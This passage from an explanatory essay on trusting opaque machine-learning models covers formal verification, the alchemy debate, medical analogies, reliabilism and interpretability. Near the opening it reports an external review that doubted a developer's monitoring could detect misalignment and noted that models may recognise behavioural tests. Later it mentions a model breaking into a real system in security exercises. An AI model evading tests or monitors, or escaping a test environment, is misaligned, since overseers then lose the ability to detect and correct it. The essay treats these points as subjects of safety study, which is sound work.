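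Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such a catastrophe, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. Examples left out of the public version also made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

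The argument from limited capability is strong while models remain limited. If a model cannot carry out an attack, it doesn't matter how it would behave given the chance, or whether it recognised the tests of its behaviour, though researchers have to be sure that it was trying when it failed. The argument stops working once models become more capable, and the loss record gives little reason to expect that to happen slowly. A company would then need good evidence about how its models behave, and METR found that evidence inadequate.

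### Proofs about a model of the world

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), by David Dalrymple and colleagues, proposes replacing such judgements with proofs, using a system with three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's outputs affect the world. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier produces a checkable proof that the AI satisfies the specification if the world model is right.

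For an AI program that controls a patient's insulin pump, the world model might be that one unit of insulin lowers blood glucose by at most 3 millimoles per litre and that nothing else lowers it. The specification requires glucose to stay above 4. If the program can give only one unit at a time, only when glucose is above 8, and only after the previous unit has stopped working, glucose can never fall to 5 or below. The proof covers every situation the world model allows, even those that no test would include. It applies even if the program contains a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the limits on the program's output hold.

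Now suppose the patient has exercised hard, and one unit lowers their glucose by 5. Their glucose can then fall from just above 8 to just above 3, which is dangerously low. The proof contains no mistake, but one of its premises was false for this patient, and people can learn such a premise only from measurements, not from a proof. Andrew Dickson makes this objection in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024). He argues that a proof is about symbols rather than the physical world, and that nobody can describe something like a human body completely enough for a proof about the description to hold for the body itself.

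The total variation distance shows how much an error in the world model can cost. If the proof limits the probability of harm to ε, and the world model's probabilities are within a distance d of the true ones, then

probability of harm ≤ ε + d

If ε is one in a million and d is 1%, the guarantee is only about 1%. Better proofs can reduce ε, but only observations can show that d is small, and those observations raise the same questions about sampling as any other test.

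A partial answer is to make the world model more conservative. If one unit is assumed to lower glucose by up to 6, the proof covers the patient who exercised, but the program can no longer give a whole unit until glucose is above 10. As with conformal prediction, protecting against more possibilities makes the result less useful. Doctors may know a safe range for a pump, but nobody has a credible mathematical description of all the ways an AI's advice to millions of people could lead to harm.

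The approach looks more promising for narrower claims. A company could try to prove that a program running inside a test environment cannot reach any system outside it. If Anthropic had done this for its security exercises, the proof would have rested on the false assumption that the environment had no internet connection. But checking whether a computer is connected to the internet is much easier than predicting what a network with billions of weights will do.

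## The argument over trusting what works without knowing why

Nobody can yet predict from a large network's weights what it will do in every situation. Some researchers see this as a reason to distrust these networks, while others consider it normal for a young technology.

### The alchemy talk

In December 2017, Ali Rahimi and Benjamin Recht received an award at NIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, for a ten-year-old paper. The paper had introduced the random sine and cosine inputs that Malamud and colleagues later used to predict stock returns. In the acceptance speech, Rahimi compared machine learning to alchemy. Alchemists made useful discoveries, but they believed they could turn base metals into gold. Rahimi thought deep learning had likewise produced methods that worked without anyone understanding them.

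In *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), Rahimi and Recht explained that they used "rigour" mainly to mean better experiments, rather than more theorems. They argued that people who don't know what each part of a method does will waste effort and repeat mistakes, and that competing for benchmark scores does not teach them this. They wanted controlled experiments like those physicists run, and called "because it worked" a justification of last resort.

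Rahimi and Recht give an example that bears on why networks generalise. Researchers adjust a network's design until gradient descent, the usual training method, works well on it. A faster method may then do worse on new cases, which makes gradient descent look especially good at learning. Rahimi and Recht think this is only a selection effect, because researchers discarded the designs that did not suit gradient descent.

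They withdrew part of another example. An engineer's training run had failed after a change in how the software rounded numbers. A colleague traced the failure to Adam, a version of gradient descent that keeps a running average v of the squared gradients g²:

v ← β·v + (1 − β)·g²

The Adam optimizer divides each step by the square root of v, a running average of squared gradients that starts at zero. The software had rounded β, the weight given to the previous average, from 0.999 to 1, so v stayed at zero and the program divided by zero. Rahimi and Recht conceded that this was an ordinary software bug. It still slightly supports their case, because the failure stopped being a mystery once somebody investigated it.

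Yann LeCun, in *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, called the comparison insulting and wrong. LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, argued that inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, so a field that waits for theory will discard methods that work. He said this had already happened to neural networks. Nobody could prove that training them would find the best weights, so by his account researchers abandoned them for more than ten years in favour of methods with proofs. He compared that choice to looking for lost keys under a streetlight after losing them elsewhere.

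LeCun's account of the lost decade is only partly convincing. Breiman reported in 2001 that support vector machines had proved more accurate than neural networks, so researchers who switched to them had test results as well as theorems to support their choice. The blog post *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* agrees with LeCun that people who need a practical result shouldn't limit themselves to methods that theory can explain, but defends starting with what theory can explain when the goal is understanding. Researchers can begin with the simplest cases and work outwards, as those who hope for a "learning mechanics" are doing.

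The two sides disagreed less than their tone suggests. LeCun wanted more theory, and Rahimi and Recht did not want researchers to invent less. They also agreed that batch normalisation, which rescales the signals inside a network during training, worked very well although nobody understood why. Its inventors had attributed its success to keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs steady. In 2018 Shibani Santurkar and colleagues tested this by adding noise that made the distributions unsteady again, and the networks trained almost as well as before. Engineers had been right to use the method, but the explanation would have misled anyone who used it to predict when the method would fail.

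### Steam engines and sedatives

LeCun wrote that calling machine learning alchemy was like criticising James Watt for not being Sadi Carnot. The dates support him, since Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769 and Carnot published his theory of heat engines in 1824. Some of his other examples are weaker, such as his claim that the computer came before computer science. Alan Turing worked out what a general-purpose computer could and could not do in 1936, before anyone had built an electronic one.

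Watt had no theory of heat engines, but he ran the kind of experiment that Rahimi and Recht asked for. He measured how much steam a model engine used and found that most of it went into reheating the cylinder, which cooled on every stroke. So he moved the cooling to a separate chamber. Similarly, when the Wright brothers' gliders produced less lift than published tables predicted, they built a wind tunnel and tested about 200 wing shapes.

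Carnot's theory later gave engineers something that records of existing engines could not, which was a limit on every possible engine. In its modern form, the largest share of heat that an engine can turn into work is

1 − T_cold / T_hot

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For steam at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, the limit is 19%. At 500°C it is 61%, so engineers knew that they should aim for hotter steam.

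Theory was less important for safety. Steamboat boilers often exploded, and in 1852 the US Congress required inspectors to test them every year at one and a half times their working pressure. Inspectors could do this without knowing thermodynamics. But the test went beyond normal operating conditions, unlike an ordinary held-out test of a machine learning model.

The history of drugs also supports both sides. A West German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and many women took it during pregnancy. By the time the company withdrew it in 1961, it had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children. The drug worked well as a sedative, but that didn't show it was safe for an embryo. Researchers did not identify the protein responsible for the defects until 2010. By then doctors had been prescribing thalidomide for years to treat complications of leprosy and a blood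 cancer, with strict precautions against pregnancy, because trials in patients with those conditions had shown that it helped.

### The argument from medicine

In 2019 the philosopher Alex John London defended black-box models by comparing them to medical treatments. He argued that medical theories are often incomplete or wrong, and that careful testing is better evidence than a plausible mechanism. Doctors already rely on treatments nobody can explain, such as lithium for mood disorders, and he saw no reason to demand more of a predictive model. He also argued that preferring a simpler model that makes more mistakes would harm patients.

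Medicine offers good evidence that a plausible theory doesn't guarantee a treatment will work. Roughly nine out of ten drugs that enter development never win approval, although most have a plausible mechanism. Surgeons long performed radical mastectomies on the theory that removing more tissue would keep breast cancer from returning, until trials showed otherwise. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took beta-carotene and vitamin A in the hope of preventing it, but they developed the disease at a 28% higher rate than those who took a placebo.

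The best reply is that a randomised trial proves more than a held-out test. In a trial, researchers assign the treatment at random, so a large difference in outcomes almost certainly comes from the treatment. A held-out test only compares predictions with what happened under the care patients were already receiving.

London discusses a neural network that researchers fitted in the 1990s to predict which pneumonia patients would die. It gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others because hospitals had sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the score to decide who could go home, some patients with asthma might have been sent home and died. London answers that the network was right about the risk under normal care, and that the mistake would have been to use it for a different question. He would therefore restrict predictors to the exact tasks they were validated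 for, compare them with standard care in prospective trials, and keep auditing them.

That is a much stricter standard than a good test score, which Epic's sepsis model had before it performed poorly in Michigan. The pneumonia researchers found the asthma problem without a trial, because they had fitted readable rules to the same data and one of the rules linked asthma to lower risk. A trial might have revealed the problem too, but some patients might have died as a result.

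Drugs are also more stable than predictors. Aspirin is the same molecule it was a century ago, and human bodies have changed little. But the pneumonia network depended on a hospital's routines, which can change in a week.

### Reliable processes

In 2018, Juan Durán and Nico Formanek made a general argument for trusting a system's track record. Their view, computational reliabilism, is that a person is justified in believing a result if a reliable computer process produced it. According to Hatherley's *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025), supporters of this view judge reliability by how well people have designed, tested and maintained the system, whether it uses established scientific knowledge, and whether the relevant communities accept it. A track record is therefore only part of the evidence, which also includes some theory.

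Termine, Ratti and Facchini argue in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness* that people can build a learned model with almost no theory of its subject, but they need such a theory to use it in science. For example, a programmer can fit a network to mass spectra without knowing chemistry, but someone has to know whether next year's samples come from the same kinds of compound.

*Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) applies reliabilism to a hard case. The Event Horizon Telescope combines radio dishes around the world to photograph black holes. Because there are so few dishes, many very different images fit the data, and the imaging programs have to add assumptions, such as how smooth the image is. The work is slow. The famous 2019 picture used data from 2017, and a 2025 result used data from 2021. Learned models could speed it up, but astronomers cannot check the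 resulting picture by observing the black hole up close.

Doboszewski and Elder conclude that astronomers can still establish that an opaque program is reliable, as long as other methods independently check its results. They worry more about training a program on simulations of the gas around our galaxy's central black hole, because nobody fully understands why those simulations succeed or fail, and the program could reproduce their errors perfectly.

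Their condition is sensible but restrictive. People often want a black box because no other method works. For an untried economic policy, there may be no second method or past record to check its predictions against.

### Reliable for which cases?

Reliability also depends on which cases we count. Hatherley points out that a model may be more reliable than doctors for the whole population but less reliable for one community or one disease, and that there may be no obvious reason to prefer one comparison over another.

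Suppose a diagnosis is either yes or no, a model is right 90% of the time and a doctor 80%, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, one of them must be right. The model is right and the doctor wrong in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of cases, and the reverse happens in 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%, so the model is right in 69% of their disagreements. Now suppose that for patients over 80 the model is right only 70% of the time, while the doctor is still right 80% of the time. The model is then right in only 37% of disagreements. A doctor who knows only the overall figures will defer to the model about an 85-year-old patient when they should not.

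A reliabilist can answer that this is a reason to keep more detailed records, not to abandon them. That is right, but results for small groups have wide margins of error, and there is no limit to the number of possible groups.

Hatherley said in 2025 that it was rare for anyone to show conclusively that a system was more reliable than human experts, and that such claims had usually proved exaggerated or misleading. These claims need to be checked where the system is used, as was true of the sepsis model. But some learned models have strong records against the best alternative, as WeatherNext Cyclones has against ECMWF's physics-based ensemble.

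A model's excellent record is little use to someone who thinks it got their own case wrong. In *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, Huang and Grote (2026) distinguish justifying a model's use for a whole population from giving one person grounds to challenge a decision. Lenders can tell a rejected applicant that a slightly higher income would have changed the decision, but Huang and Grote doubt that this helps much if the problem was an error in the data. They suggest letting applicants test a limited number of changes of their own. Someone who suspects their postcode counted against them could then change it and see whether the decision changes.

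### After an update

When conditions change, the usual remedy is to refit the model, but the existing track record is then that of a different model. Hatherley calls one consequence "update opacity", meaning that even experts cannot say why the new version gives a different answer from the old one for the same inputs. If two hospitals update their copies separately, a doctor who works at both may get different answers for identical patients.

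Updating a model can make doctors who use it less accurate, even when the new version is more accurate than the old one. Suppose the old version was right about 900 patients in every 1,000, and the doctors had learned to recognise the kinds of patient it got wrong and to correct every mistake. The new version is right about 930. It fixes 70 of the old mistakes but makes 40 new ones, in kinds of patient the doctors no longer check. The model's error rate has fallen from 10% to 7%, but the combined error rate of model and doctors has risen from zero to 4%. Hatherley cites experiments in which updates reduced combined accuracy in this way, although people eventually adjusted.

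Developers can measure the problem with a compatibility score, the share of the old version's right answers that the new version also gets right. Here the score is 860 out of 900, or 96%. Requiring 100% would prevent surprises of this kind, but it would also rule out an update that fixed a thousand mistakes and introduced one.

Human experts also change their minds, often without telling anyone, and Hatherley considers whether worrying more about software is a double standard. He answers that people can ask a colleague for reasons, and that one program may affect millions of decisions at once.

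An updated model need not start without a track record. If the hospital has kept 10,000 old cases that nobody used to train the new version, it can test the update overnight with a margin of error of 1.4 percentage points. But hospitals often update a model because conditions have changed, and then the old cases are the wrong ones to test on. With 300 recent cases, the margin is 7.8 points. Manufacturers who agree on future changes with the FDA in advance face the same shortage of recent data.

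### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argued in a 2019 article that people should avoid these problems by not using black boxes for high-stakes decisions, rather than by explaining them after the fact. An explanation of a black box is a second, simpler model that imitates it. If the imitation were perfect, nobody would need the black box, so the explanation must sometimes be wrong. If it matches the black box in 90% of cases, it gives a false account of the other 10%, and a reader cannot tell which those are. Rudin also relies on the premise she used against Breiman, that readable models are usually just as accurate.

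Her best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. Its formula is secret and can use more than 100 items of information. Rudin and her colleagues found a rule that predicted about as well on records from Florida. It predicts a new arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences, and anyone with more than three previous offences, and no arrest for everyone else. Defendants can check every item for errors and see that the rule counts youth against them. They can also see that it predicts arrests, which depend partly on where the police patrol. The rule may still be unfair, but people can argue about its fairness much more easily because they can read it.

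Critics dispute the premise that black boxes are more accurate. HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'* reports that Boris Babic, Glenn Cohen and colleagues wrote that black boxes remain the basis of decisions because they are typically the most accurate models. London made a similar assumption about the pneumonia case, and in the 1990s the neural network had been more accurate than logistic regression. But in 2015 Rich Caruana and colleagues fitted a readable model to pneumonia data. It added up one curve for each input and a few for pairs of inputs. Its AUC was 0.86, compared with 0.85 for a random forest. Doctors could see the asthma effect on a graph, and the developers could remove it from the model.

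This result supports Rudin's position for tabular data, as Hoadley's scorecard and the corrected studies of civil war did. For photographs and language, nobody has a readable model that is nearly as accurate as the opaque ones.

People who use a black box may still want explanations. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* accepts that these explanations are approximations but argues that they can improve the combined accuracy of doctors and AI and help doctors justify their decisions. The evidence is mixed. Hatherley cites one study in which adding explanations made overall performance worse, and another in which the explanations looked reassuring even for an untrained network.

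### Intellectual debt

The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain worries instead about what happens when unexplained systems accumulate. In 2019 he called the gap between having an answer and knowing why it works "intellectual debt". Like a loan, an unexplained answer is useful immediately, but it may cause trouble later, when it fails and nobody knows where to look. Medicine has managed a fair amount of this debt, as when doctors used aspirin before anyone knew how it worked. Zittrain expects machine learning to create far more of it, with systems that use one another's outputs.

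He illustrates the danger with a book about flies that two sellers offered on Amazon in 2011. One seller's program set its price at 0.9983 times the other's, and the other's program set its price at 1.2706 times the first's. Each round of changes therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.2706 = 1.268

which would take a price from $100 to $1 million in 39 rounds. One price reached almost $24 million before anyone intervened. Both rules were simple, and each makes sense on its own. The failure came from combining them.

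Learned models can affect each other in less visible ways. Suppose a hospital's sepsis alerts prompt doctors to order more antibiotics, and its readmission model uses antibiotic orders as an input. When the vendor updates the sepsis model, the readmission model's inputs change too. The readmission model's test score may no longer apply, even though nobody has changed that model.

The natural reply is to test the whole combination, and to follow Breiman in getting an accurate predictor first and studying it afterwards. A hospital that controls both models can test them together, but the booksellers could not have done so because neither knew about the other's program.

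### Explaining the model and explaining the world

People who demand understanding often confuse understanding what a model does with understanding the thing it predicts. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that the first does not lead to the second, even when the model is perfectly reliable and the explanation of it is perfectly faithful. We check reliability by comparing the model's predictions with outcomes, and faithfulness by comparing the explanation with the model. Neither check tests what causes the outcomes, so passing both cannot establish a cause.

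London cites an example from hospital records in which a negative cocaine test was associated with a higher chance of readmission. A faithful explanation might report that a model relies on this result, but a negative test can hardly make anyone ill. Perhaps doctors order the test for patients who already have other problems. Stopping the tests would not reduce readmissions, but it would remove a useful input from the model.

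Oh and Jin accept that such an explanation can suggest hypotheses for scientists to test. They also agree with reliabilists that a model's good record can justify believing its predictions without knowing why they are right. Their objection applies to people who want to learn about nature from the model, or to change an outcome by changing an input.

It has less force against people who only want to know whether a model is safe to use. When researchers found that the skin cancer network relied on surgical ink, they learned nothing about cancer, but they had good reason not to trust the network in a clinic. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wants researchers to understand large AI models in this way. He argues that because they cannot see the mechanisms inside these models, they cannot reliably predict harmful behaviour or rule it out.

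### Can anyone read a large network?

Neurons that respond to unrelated things had long discouraged researchers who try to interpret networks. One neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons stores several unrelated concepts in each. This is mathematically plausible. In a space with 1,000 dimensions, two random directions typically overlap by only about 0.03, where 1 means identical, so a layer with 1,000 neurons can represent far more than 1,000 concepts that barely interfere with each other. If networks work this way, researchers can't interpret them by looking at single neurons and have to train a second model to separate the concepts.

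In October 2026, Nick Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread this evidence. Cammarata, a researcher at the startup Goodfire, had helped develop the study of single neurons and had believed in superposition. He now thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share (*Media Monitor*, 2026, summarizing a report by MIT Technology Review). He blames much of the remaining confusion on InceptionV1's design and weak tools. At first he found almost no readable neurons in the model's last layer, but he says 99% to 100% of the neurons there are easy to interpret when later design improvements are added, with no change in size or training data. He believes researchers can now understand most neurons in models with up to trillions of weights.

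Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and others are sceptical. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford considers it little more than a hunch, and that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Both Cammarata and Hilton could be right, because researchers might know what most neurons respond to and still not understand how the neurons work together. A convincing test would be to predict from the neurons how a model will behave on an unusual input, and then run it.

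Anthropic's interpretability team has become less ambitious. It originally aimed to break models down into understandable parts and describe how those parts produce behaviour. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced on 3 December that the team now concentrates on work that could improve safety within 18 months. A complete account has proved difficult, and partial ones have become more urgent. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading their text reveals less, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it broke into a real system. The team has had more success translating a network's internal activity into text. Anthropic already uses such tools for monitoring, but Lindsey does not think they are reliable enough to be the main defence.

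Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier, described in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* still argues for seeking full understanding, starting with small models, because the reward would be so large, but it concedes that full understanding might not be possible.

Some opacity may be permanent. Stein and Raidl argue that training is hard to understand because it depends sensitively on the starting weights and the data, and because each adjustment affects the next. Removing these features would change how networks learn. But researchers might still work out what a finished network does without understanding how it came to have its weights.

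People could reasonably demand to understand a large model before relying on it if Cammarata is right, but that demand would amount to a ban on relying on such models if he is wrong. Lindsey's tools offer partial understanding, but they raise the same question about trusting what works without knowing why. A program that translates a network's activity into text is usually a trained model itself, and people have to judge it largely by its record.

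### How often conditions change, and what an error costs

Suppose a hospital can choose between a black box that is wrong 5% of the time under familiar conditions and a readable model that is wrong 7% of the time. After a change that nobody has noticed, the black box is wrong 40% of the time. The readable model is wrong only 15% of the time, because the staff spot its worst rules and override them. If a share p of cases comes from changed conditions, the two models make equally many errors when

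5(1 − p) + 40p = 7(1 − p) + 15p

which gives p = 7.4%. Below that the black box is better, and above it the readable model is.

These invented numbers illustrate the disputes. Rudin would reject the difference between the first two figures for most tabular data. If both models were wrong 5% of the time under familiar conditions, the readable one would never be worse. London would accept the difference but insist on audits, so that a change would soon be noticed. The 15% is also doubtful, because Miller and colleagues found that on images like those in the original test, simple models lost about as much accuracy as complicated ones with the same score. Readability helps only if someone reads the model and knows enough to correct it.

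If every error becomes ten times as harmful, the break-even point is still 7.4%, because both sides of the equation grow equally. But it falls to 2.6% if errors made after a change are three times as harmful as ordinary ones, for instance because they affect many patients before anyone reacts. More harmful errors also make it worth spending more on audits, experiments and attempts to understand the model. Rahimi made this point in the alchemy talk, where he was content with alchemy for sharing photographs but not for health care.

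People have to estimate p from what they know about the subject, because a held-out test contains only past cases and so cannot measure it. Chemistry gave good reason to expect a low p for Breiman's chlorine detector, but Google had no comparable reason to expect a low p for flu searches.
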